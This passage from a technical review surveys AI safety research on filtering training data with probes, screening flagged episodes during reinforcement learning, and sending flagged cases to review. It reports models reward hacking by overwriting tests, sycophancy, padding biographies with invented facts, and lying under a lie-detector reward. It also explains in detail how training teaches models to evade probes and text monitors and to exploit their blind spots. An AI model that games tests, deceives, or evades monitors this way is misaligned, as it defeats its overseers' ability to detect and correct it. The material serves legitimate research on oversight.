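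The largest reduction, 84%, came from a coarser intervention that dropped every pair containing a response from any of four language models. Twenty models had written the responses in the dataset, and the researchers chose the four whose accepted responses appeared disproportionately among the top-ranked pairs. If the twenty models had contributed equally, this rule would discard about 37% of the data, so part of its success may come from how much it removes. The rule could help against evasion because it also removes bad pairs that the probe missed, provided they came from the same models. However, each ranking method picked a different four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 difference vectors one by one and took the highest similarity.

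Goodfire estimates that scoring the whole dataset costs about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the language-model judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts used to build it, the researchers started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction. The same judge model scored all 3.2 million responses. Judging the dataset's 756,000 responses cost $500, so at the same price per response the search would have cost around $2,100, or somewhat less if the responses were short refusals. The gradient method uses the same 150 prompts and so shares this cost, but the judge doesn't need them. The probe is cheap for a developer who already has one or wants to screen many datasets.

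### Screening data with persona vectors

Goodfire's method extends an idea that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is an internal direction for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy, which developers can use for steering as well as for detection. To screen a dataset before training, they compute each example's projection difference,

*score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]*

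where *v* is the persona vector, *y* is the response in the dataset and *y′* is the response the current model would give to the same prompt. The second term matters because a response that the model would have written anyway can teach it little, however malicious it looks. A cheaper version, the vector filter, leaves that term out and uses *v · a(x, y)* alone, which spares the developer from generating a response to every prompt.

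*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives both scores as approximations to influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The full calculation multiplies the gradient of the trait on a test prompt by the inverse of the Hessian, a very large matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and then by the gradient of the loss on the training example. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix removes the part that takes the most compute. Dropping another matrix, which links the activations on the test prompt to those on the training example, leaves the dot product of *v* with the loss gradient at a single layer. The projection difference replaces that gradient with the difference between the two responses' activations. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142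 seconds and an ordinary influence function 1,161 seconds.

Kowal and colleagues tested the shortcuts on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. Each of their four datasets was half benign and half bad. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the test, as with medical advice and offensive opinions. They were much less reliable when the bad data was mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The derivation would lead us to expect this, because the matrix that the shortcut drops describes how an update on one text changes the activations on another. A wrong solution contains little malice for a persona vector to detect, even if training on it makes the model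 malicious elsewhere.

They also filtered a real dataset of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training a base model on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Keeping 5% of a dataset amounts to 3 nats of selection, far more than removing the toxic 3% would require, so most of that selection must have acted on something other than toxicity. Filtering this aggressively can unintentionally change a model's style and subject matter.

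### When removing examples changes little

Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, tried the same approach on everyday chatbot habits, and it mostly failed. They trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that seemed to emerge, including heavy use of bold type, a left-leaning slant and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a probe, a judge model or another method ranked as most responsible. For nearly every behaviour, this did no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the dataset did not make the model use such phrases less often. Even after they deleted every bold marker from the training data, the model used bold as often as before.

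Their best explanation is that the model had already learned these habits earlier in training, as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings the persona out. Training on coding problems alone increased every behaviour to some degree except refusal, which was also the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. Filtering therefore seems to remove what the dataset teaches but has little effect on what the model learned before. The Goodfire result, which concerned when a model refuses, fits this pattern.

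Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a labeled mixture of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
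| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The probe's TPR of 76.4% is close to that in the 1,000-example calculation, but it also removed 1,417 harmless conversations, an FPR of 24%. The judge did far better, and when bad examples are this obvious from the text, a developer has little reason to use an internal detector except to save money. Oddly, the influence function removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so the harm evidently depends on more than the number of bad examples left in the data.

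Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using datasets containing only bad advice. A model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. On a mixture of good and bad advice, a text classifier told the two apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, against 0.917 for the influence scores), but filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering with the classifier.

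The 20 bad examples that survive the filter in the calculation could therefore cause much more or much less than a fifth of the original harm, which a detector's TPR doesn't show because it counts every miss equally. An example's influence also varies between models. Paulo and colleagues found that two models' rankings of the same examples sometimes correlated negatively. They also found that filtering generally worked best with scores from the model about to be trained, so a developer who uses another model's scores should expect a weaker effect.

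### Traits that survive a perfect filter

A dataset can teach a model a bad trait even when no single example displays it. Subliminal learning is the extreme case. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue number sequences. They discard every continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say that its favourite animal is a cat. A filter that runs the examples through a frozen model, without the teacher's instruction, has almost nothing to flag.

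Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning a small correction to the weights instead of adjusting them all, and its rank sets how complex the correction can be. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on context. At one rank, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Subliminal learning therefore looks like a smaller threat to filtering than it did in the original demonstrations. But the strongest effects appeared in OpenAI's models, and since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, outsiders cannot tell whether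 the same explanation applies there.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* shows that training GPT-4o-mini only on its own honest solutions to coding problems can make it cheat more on new problems of the same kind. The researchers gave the model problems in which one of the tests was wrong, with a system prompt that urged it to pass the tests even by special-casing the answer. It cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked the final 146 examples with a judge model and partly by hand. Cheating rose when they trained the model on these examples without the system prompt, and fell when they left the prompt in place during training.

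The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of the reasoning traces included a mention of the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. The model learned to think about passing tests without being asked to, and on other problems that thinking led to a hack. Training on the same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, it reduced cheating, but by less than training with the original prompt did. The effect carried over to other models, so it cannot be purely subliminal.

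Even a detector that caught every bad final answer would have made no difference here, since there were none left to remove. An internal detector might help if the developer also ran it over the reasoning and removed examples in which the model seriously considered cheating, even if it never wrote the thought down. The researchers did not try this. They also did not train on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect.

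### Whether the detector still works afterwards

Of the experiments that used probes to choose training data, only *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* measured how well probes worked on the trained model. It used a probe to build preference pairs, which is not filtering in the strict sense. The researchers took 10,000 toxic online comments and sampled five replies to each from Gemma 3 1B, a small model that had received no safety training. A probe at layer 20 scored the replies, and for each comment the least toxic reply became the preferred response and the most toxic became the rejected one. This selects more strongly than filtering does, because training also lowers the probability of the rejected reply. But because all the replies came from the starting model, the procedure amounts to a single round of selection on the model's own output.

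The supervised runs included the probe's score in the loss, so they show the effect of rewarding the model directly for its score. In the table, retrained probes are new probes fitted to the finished model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
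| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. Preference learning with a probe cut this by more than a third and left the probes accurate, including those used to choose the pairs, which had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.987. In the supervised runs, the probes used in the loss had AUROCs of 0.942 with one probe and 0.958 with ten, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. New probes recovered almost all of the difference in the one-probe run, where the model had apparently learned to evade the original probe slightly while still representing toxicity in a form that a new linear probe could detect. In the ten-probe run, new probes did no better than those in the loss. The researchers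 think the penalty lowered all the scores but kept their order. If so, AUROC would not reflect the drop, and a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic replies until someone reset it.

The researchers suggest that preference learning preserves detection because the model must distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones, and so must keep the features that the probe uses. But training on pairs chosen by a text classifier also requires the model to distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones, and detection suffered most in that run. The retrained probes also did slightly or much worse than the old ones after all three DPO runs, which is puzzling because a new probe should do at least as well if it has enough examples. The 0.770 may partly reflect how few toxic replies the trained model still produced. The study ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on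 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. It supports the modest claim that one round of selection by a probe need not ruin detection, for a property that is easy to see in the text.

Evidence is missing on whether a probe still works on a model retrained on filtered data. Goodfire reported how its retrained models behaved but not how its probe performed on them, and Kowal and colleagues left a systematic comparison of base and fine-tuned models to future work. After filtering, OLMo 2 still gave more than a third as many harmful responses as before. Scoring those responses with the original probe would take little compute and would show whether the probe misses them.

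## Dropping flagged episodes during reinforcement learning

Screening selects episodes at every step of reinforcement learning while the model keeps changing, unlike filtering a fixed dataset, which happens once. Most of the evidence on screening comes from two studies, eleven months apart, in which one team trained the same small model on the same coding loophole and reached partly opposite conclusions.

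### Screening inside a GRPO step

Suppose the model makes *G* attempts at a problem. Attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, and *fᵢ* is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise. Under a penalty of size *λ*, the developer subtracts *λfᵢ* from the reward and computes the advantages over the whole group:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − λfᵢ − m) / σ*

Here *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all *G* adjusted rewards. A large enough penalty gives flagged attempts a negative advantage.

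Under screening, the developer takes *m* and *σ* from the unflagged attempts alone:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / σ* if *fᵢ* = 0, and *Aᵢ* = 0 if *fᵢ* = 1

A flagged attempt then has no effect on the policy gradient, either directly or through the average reward. Training still favors missed cheats over flagged ones, as in the earlier ten-episode example, but by less than it would under a penalty.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, explain why flagged attempts should be left out of the group's average reward as well as the update. Cheats tend to earn high rewards, which is why training reinforces them. If they stay in the average, they raise it and leave the other attempts with negative advantages on balance, which the researchers found harmed stability in a related method. But if removing flagged attempts leaves only one in a group,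 its reward equals the average and its advantage is zero. The same happens when all the remaining attempts earn the same reward. The model learns nothing from such groups, so heavy screening shrinks the effective batch by more than the number of flagged attempts.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a method that falls between screening and a penalty. It measures how far each attempt's activations lie along a direction associated with cheating, standardizes the result within the group to get *zᵢ*, and reduces the attempt's advantage according to *α · max(zᵢ, 0)*, where *α* sets the strength. This removes part of the incentive to evade the detector, because an attempt that already scores below the group average gains nothing by scoring lower. Attempts that score above average can still improve their advantage by lowering their scores, so the method is closer to a penalty.

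### The first benchmark

In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would test the solution. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, the model's function replaced the real tests. The researchers counted a response as cheating when it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. They defined an outbreak of cheating as the point in a run when cheating responses outnumbered correct ones.

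Neither the prompt nor any preparatory training encouraged the model to do this, and it tried to in only 0.09% of responses before reinforcement learning. It then found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After 200 steps without intervention, it cheated on test problems 79% of the time. In another 14% of responses, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests.

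The researchers then compared screening against a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution, using three random seeds for each combination of method and detector. With perfect labels, the trained model cheated about 0% of the time under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. With a linear probe, cheating broke out in one of the screening runs and none of the penalty runs. The third detector, a text monitor built on Claude Haiku 4.5, fell to about 50% accuracy at spotting cheats during training. The penalty still gave some protection with this monitor, but cheating broke out in two of the three screening runs. Across all three detectors, cheating ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

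Screening did slightly less harm to coding ability than a penalty did. After adjusting for detector accuracy, the models trained with screening had a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under screening wastes an honest attempt, but under a penalty it also pushes the model away from everything in that attempt, because GRPO applies a single advantage to all of an episode's tokens.

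### How screening lets cheating through

Some of the screening runs failed because the detector flagged too much. Let *c* be the share of attempts that are cheats and *h* the share that are honest successes. After screening, cheats make up this fraction of the successes that training reinforces:

*c(1 − TPR) / [c(1 − TPR) + h(1 − FPR)]*

Early in training, with 1% cheats, 20% honest successes, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, cheats make up about 0.5% of the successful episodes that remain after filtering. If cheats later rise to 40% of attempts, honest successes fall to 10%, and the FPR rises to 50%, that fraction becomes 44%, even though the detector still catches 90% of cheats. False alarms increase the fraction because they remove honest successes while the missed cheats remain.

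Something close to this happened in a run with the probe. The probe's accuracy fell sharply, the share of attempts screened out passed 50%, and missed cheats came to dominate each update. In another run, the text monitor flagged nearly everything, and almost all of the few remaining attempts were cheats. The researchers call this over-screening. Once it starts, cheating can become dominant within a few steps.

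Screening can also fail when the labels are perfect, because it removes cheats but leaves related behaviour in the training data. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at one problem and overwrites the tests in five of them. One attempt in each set of five has correct code. Screening drops the four wrong solutions that overwrite the tests, since they are cheats, and keeps the other four wrong solutions as failures. With a reward of 1 for success, the six remaining attempts average 1/3. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages sum to +2/3 for the remaining overwriting attempt and −2/3 for the other five. Overwriting did not help the model solve the problem, but training favours it because screening removed the wrong solutions that used it and kept the correct one. With a penalty equal to the reward, the four cheats would count as failures and the two sets would have equal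 total advantages.

In real runs, some responses that overwrite the tests fail even their own version of the tests. These stay in the group as failures and weaken this effect. The effect still fits the results in *Steering RL Training*, where responses that overwrote the tests without counting as cheats kept growing more common under perfect screening, and full cheating then slowly increased too.

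The problem was larger than the 0.9% suggested. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated perfect-label screening with ten seeds and 400 steps, and cheating broke out in four of the ten runs. If the true breakout rate is 40%, three seeds would show no breakout about 22% of the time. The longer runs also gave cheating more time to develop.

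A developer can respond by lowering the detector's threshold so that it also catches the related behaviour. This raises the number of false alarms, which increases the risk of over-screening.

### Why most penalty runs failed in the second study

The 2026 study covered three environments, with ten seeds for each condition. In the coding environment, the researchers no longer assumed that a developer had examples of the cheat in advance. They trained the standard probe on other kinds of deception, such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, and set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on that data. On the coding task, the probe caught 51% of cheats at an FPR of 9.6%. When the researchers used this probe as a penalty, cheating still emerged in most runs, and the trained models were slightly worse at coding than the original model.

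A simple sum explains much of this. Take the reward for a correct solution as 1 and the penalty as *w*. A cheat that always passes its own tests earns 1 − *w* · TPR on average. An honest attempt earns *p* − *w* · FPR, where *p* is the model's success rate, because the detector flags some honest work as well. Honest attempts therefore earn more when

*w (TPR − FPR) > 1 − p*

The next table applies this to the detectors in the coding experiments. The last two columns give the success rate above which honest attempts earn more than cheating, first for a penalty equal to the reward and then for one twice as large. The researchers trained the in-domain probe on examples of this same cheat, and its FPR is derived from its accuracy, precision and TPR.

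| Detector | TPR | FPR | Penalty equal to reward | Penalty twice the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain probe, strict threshold | 13% | 1% | 88% | 76% |
| Out-of-domain probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 59% | 17% |
| Out-of-domain probe, low threshold | 88% | 40% | 52% | 3% |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
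| In-domain probe | 92% | 6% | 13% | 0% |

The model solved 20% of the standard training problems before training and about 35% by the time cheating began. With the standard out-of-domain probe and a penalty equal to the reward, cheating yielded more net reward than honest work from the start, so the model did not need to evade the probe. With the in-domain probe, honest work yielded comfortably more than cheating.

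This explains much of the difference between the two studies. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was also in-domain, with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the later out-of-domain probe. When Wong and colleagues used an in-domain probe as a penalty in 2026, it again suppressed cheating, though on somewhat easier problems. They trained that probe on cheating responses from three earlier runs without any intervention. A developer with such responses already knows about the loophole and may be able to close it.

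The averages don't show what happens on problems the model cannot solve. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so when *p* is zero and the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, cheating earns more on average than failing unless the detector catches every cheat. In one 2025 run, the penalty relied on labels that were 90% accurate. A correct solution added 3 to the reward, correct formatting added 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. A cheat therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, and cheating came to dominate. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the cheat's average to −0.1, but a larger penalty also does more harm to honest attempts that the detector wrongly flags.

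Screening has no threshold of this kind. It drops the cheats that the detector catches without penalizing them, and missed cheats keep their full reward. Screening therefore cannot make the average advantage of cheating negative, however good the detector is, as long as missed cheats earn at least the average reward of the surviving group. That may be why penalties looked better in 2025, when the probe was accurate and nobody had measured how a penalty affects it.

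Easier problems help under either method, as one would expect from Nanda's argument about honest alternatives. Without a detector, cheating broke out in every run on the standard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, 49% of which the model could already solve. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the cheating.

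### Evasion through text, then through activations

In these runs the probe read the activations of the model being trained, which makes representation evasion possible. To separate this from semantic evasion, Wong and colleagues also scored each text on the original model's activations. They call the difference between the two scores representation drift. A negative value means that the probe gives the text a lower score on the trained model's activations than on the original model's.

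In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first and was enough for cheating to spread. Representation evasion appeared after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. With the out-of-domain probe, drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). The probe's scores run from 0 to 1 and its threshold was 0.48, so a shift of that size would hide any cheat that scored between 0.48 and 0.72 on the original model's activations.

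The in-domain probe did not prevent drift on new seeds. When the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its training examples, using the same seeds, they found no cheating breakouts and no drift. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed cheating, but drift averaged −0.32. The seed mainly determines the order of the training problems, so it is odd that it matters this much, and three runs is a small sample. The researchers conclude that a probe has to match the particular run very closely to prevent drift, which is impractical in large training runs. *Steering RL Training* did not measure drift, so the penalty may have weakened its probe too, even in runs that appeared clean.

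This damage can be hard to notice. In one run, the researchers lowered the out-of-domain probe's threshold until it flagged about 60% of attempts at the start of training. The model never started cheating, so all of these flags were false alarms. Over 400 steps, the flags fell almost to zero and drift reached about −0.2. A developer would have seen an honest model and a falling flag rate. But when the researchers tested the probe on stored cheats from other runs, its TPR had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole after that, the probe would have missed about half of its cheats.

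Drift under a penalty is surprising because a score in the reward sends no gradient through the probe. A possible explanation is that the model tends to write flagged text when some internal feature is strong. Making that text less probable would then weaken the feature in general, including on text where it would have been at full strength in the original model. The study did not test this explanation. The penalty used a probe at layer 22, where drift was large. There was some drift at layer 18 and none at layer 9, and scores rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A probe at a later layer might therefore have kept working.

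Semantic evasion transferred to other detectors more readily. In three runs that used a text monitor built on Qwen3 235B as a penalty, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, accuracy fell by between 30% and 34% for monitors built on three other language models, which were not used in training. This agrees with the prediction, from the debate over Nanda's post, that evasion learned through reinforcement would also work against detectors outside the training loop.

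Passing a gradient through the detector seems to damage it more than using its score in the reward. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared the two methods over three seeds. Using a linear probe's score in the reward kept cheating near zero in every run, but when the penalty was in the loss, the linear probe eventually failed to prevent cheating. By step 720, none of the detectors used in the loss flagged a set of known cheats at its original threshold, even in runs where the model still rarely cheated.

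### How much signal the detector should give

To find out how the strength of an intervention affects evasion, Wong and colleagues defined a measure they call monitor reward dominance. It is the average size of the detector's penalty divided by the rest of the reward, taken over the first 20 steps, before cheating emerges:

*D = average of |r_monitor| / (|r_format| + |r_correct|)*

The experiments varied how the developer used the detector: screening out flagged attempts, subtracting a fixed penalty from their reward, or subtracting a penalty from every attempt's reward in proportion to its detector score. They also varied the penalty's weight, which was half, equal to or twice the reward for a correct solution, and made the threshold stricter or looser, which changes how often the detector flags an attempt.

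| Use of the out-of-domain probe | Cheating | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Still broke out in some runs, through semantic evasion | No drift |
| Light or rare penalty | Not reduced | Evasion did not precede the cheating |
| Standard fixed penalty | Broke out in most runs | Average drift of −0.24 |
| Proportional penalty at double weight | 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers | Drift averaged −0.62 in runs that collapsed against probes |

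Interventions with a higher *D* suppressed cheating more (*r* = −0.65) and produced more negative drift (*r* = −0.24). The relationship with drift is weak, since *D* accounts for only about 6% of its variation. The interventions with the lowest and highest *D* are better evidence for a trade-off between suppressing cheating and preserving the detector.

Half-weight penalties and strict thresholds were too weak to stop the cheating, as the calculation above predicts. With the standard probe at half weight, honest work earns more reward than cheating only if the model already solves 79% of the problems. The model kept cheating despite occasional penalties, and training gave it little incentive to evade the probe.

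A double-weight proportional penalty, at the strong end of the range, was on average nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution. Almost every attempt lost some reward, so the reward depended mainly on the probe's score. In four of ten runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced useless answers that the probe scored as innocent. The researchers count this as evasion. That seems right, because the large drift shows that the model's activations had moved far from those the probe was built for. Such collapses occurred in only 12 of the study's 670 training runs.

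Screening prevented drift completely, even though some of the screened models learned to cheat, so learning to cheat is not enough by itself to shift the activations. The result also fits the possible explanation for drift, because a penalty makes flagged text less probable, while screening does not directly lower its probability.

Screening brought no benefit over a penalty with text monitors, which are vulnerable only to semantic evasion, so the researchers recommend it specifically for use with probes. A developer who needs the stronger deterrent of a penalty could instead run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire does, though training would still reward semantic evasion.

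### Random errors and blind spots

Wong and colleagues also built artificial detectors by taking perfect labels and flipping a random share of them. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and text monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. They also left the model at least as good at coding as the real detectors did.

A model can't learn to exploit a detector's random errors. If a detector misses one cheat in ten at random and the penalty cancels the reward, every kind of cheat earns an average of 0.8 on the scale used in the coding environment, and the model can do better only by cheating less. If instead ten kinds of cheat are equally common and the detector always catches nine of them and never the tenth, its TPR is still 90%, but the tenth kind earns the full 3.5, as much as a correct solution. Training then makes the tenth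 kind more common, which lowers the TPR. Accuracy measured before training is an average over the cheats the model writes at that point, but training favors the cheats the detector is worst at catching.

Part of the gap would exist even if the model never adapted. The out-of-domain probe was 76% accurate but caught only 51% of cheats, while a detector with 76% accuracy and random errors would catch 76% of them and so deter cheating better. The difference between true positive rate and false positive rate would therefore be a better basis for comparing detectors here than accuracy.

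False alarms that follow a pattern can occasionally help, although misses that follow a pattern are dangerous. In *Steering RL Training*, the in-domain probe was only 80% accurate during the penalty runs, yet the trained models did not cheat. When the labels were 90% accurate but had random errors, the cheating rate averaged 15%, with a breakout in one of three runs. The paper suggests that the probe was flagging precursors of cheating. If so, many of its false alarms fell on attempts that were close to cheating, and penalizing those would have kept the model further from the loophole.

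Ward and colleagues tested detectors with blind spots by training a very small model in six toy environments where a text monitor reliably caught some forms of cheating and never caught others. Penalties and screening both nearly eliminated the forms the monitor caught, but both left high rates of cheating, almost all of it in the forms the monitor missed. Screening pushes the model less strongly towards missed cheats, but this did not prevent them, because a weaker push has the same result when the blind spot is permanent and training runs for enough steps.

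They found the same for penalties with the larger Qwen3-8B, on a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model must also submit the code that checks its answer. The monitor could detect only one of the three known kinds of cheating. After training with a penalty, the model never used that kind but used another in about 26% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

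*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced this puzzle environment, had reported much better results. Flat penalties kept cheating below 20% while true performance continued to improve, and on a separate set of programming problems, larger penalties reduced cheating from 38% to 15%. Those penalties used information about which attempts really were cheats. The contrast suggests that a penalty works well when the detector's coverage is nearly complete and can mislead the developer when it is not. But Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties would fail, so their results do not show how common such gaps in coverage are in practice.

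### Screening in two other environments

Wong and colleagues applied their recommendations to two tasks without a clear-cut cheat. In the first, the model answered patients' medical questions and could earn half the usual reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A penalty from a sycophancy probe did not reduce this behavior. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold, replaced the hardest questions with easier ones, and switched to screening. Together, these changes reduced the cheating rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no intervention, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

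This worked even though the detector was weak. The probe's AUROC on the task was 0.65, and at the chosen threshold it caught 75% of the sycophantic answers while flagging 48% of the acceptable ones. Discarding about half of the good answers would ruin training in the coding environment, where correct solutions are scarce and a cheat receives the same reward as a correct solution. In the sycophancy task, a correct answer received twice the reward of a sycophantic one, so the correct answers that remained could still outweigh the sycophantic ones that the probe missed.

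In the second task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by padding them with invented facts. Screening with a hallucination probe lowered the cheating rate by only 9 points, and tests that undid one change at a time indicated that screening and easier prompts had made cheating slightly worse. A penalty from a more capable text monitor with a low threshold reduced cheating by 86.2 points. The probe had caught 68% of cheats in its test data, but it caught only about 30% of those the model wrote as cheating became more common.

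## Sending flagged cases to human review

A developer could have a person carefully review flagged episodes instead of screening them out without checking whether the detector was right. The reviewer decides whether the model lied, and training uses that verdict as the label. The detector only determines which episodes get this review. Unflagged episodes keep the label from a less thorough process, such as a quick rating by someone who had no time to check the facts.

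Careful review takes a lot of time, and a detector helps reviewers find more lies for the same amount of reading. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, a reviewer who read all 218 flagged attempts would find 120 lies, compared with about four in 218 attempts picked at random.

Sending flagged cases to human review favours unflagged lies over flagged ones as strongly as a direct penalty does, even though the reward never contains the detector's score. An unflagged lie never reaches a reviewer, so it keeps its reward. In the earlier group of ten attempts at a coding problem, if a reviewer confirms the two flagged cheats and cancels their reward, the advantages are exactly the same as if the flag had cancelled it automatically. The reviewer changes the outcome only when the detector has flagged honest work, which then gets its reward back.

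### An experiment with cheap raters and careful reviewers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this arrangement makes a model honest and when it makes the model better at lying. They call the arrangement SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). They assume that cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie, and that careful reviewers always recognize one. They point out that giving a single team of raters a probe-based alarm is equivalent to this arrangement if the alarm makes them check more carefully.

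Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question about it, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the model runs a smartphone app that has recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a faulty filter. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, while the deceptive one denies any incident and mentions that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it.

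The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the true labels. It reads the activations at the model's middle layer on the last token of the answer. They then ran it over the 58,500 examples set aside for preference learning and gave each answer a reward:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | +2 |
| Truth | +1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

A formula turns the two rewards in each pair into a probability that the truthful answer wins:

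*P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / [exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)]*

A lie the detector misses beats the truth 73% of the time, while a flagged lie beats it about 12% of the time. No people took part in the labeling. The simulated reviewers know the truth, so the experiment tests what happens when review is perfect.

Cundy and Gleave used the labeled pairs to train models with two methods, DPO and GRPO. DPO trained the model directly on the pairs. For GRPO, they first used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts how well an answer would be rated. The model being trained then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and both methods started from a copy fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

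The probe reads only the answers in the dataset, before the policy starts to train, so the policy can't earn reward by shifting its activations. Semantic evasion is the only kind of evasion that can earn reward. The policy can still learn the probe's blind spots through the reward model, which has learned from the labels which lies tend to be preferred.

### Honest under DPO, deceptive under GRPO

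With GRPO, the trained models were honest when the probe was accurate, but they lied in over 85% of their answers once its TPR fell below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, the lying rate increased gradually as the probe got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training | Probe's TPR | Answers that were lies | Probe scores on the model's answers |
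|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Close to those of honest answers |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the threshold, many well above honest answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Noticeably higher than those of honest answers |

GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. Before this training, the Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, partly because some prompts told the assistant that outsiders were forcing it to lie. DPO therefore left the model about as honest as before or somewhat more honest, even though the preference labels often rewarded lying.

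Exploration probably explains the difference. Under GRPO, the policy samples eight answers to the same question and learns which score best. DPO trains it on one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn why a particular lie won. With a TPR of 82%, the lie is labeled as the better answer in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time. It seems to have learned roughly how often lies win, but not which ones.

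### Why the model must have tailored its lies

Suppose a reviewer sees a given lie with probability *x*. The lie earns −1 if reviewed and +2 if not, so on average it earns

*−x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x*

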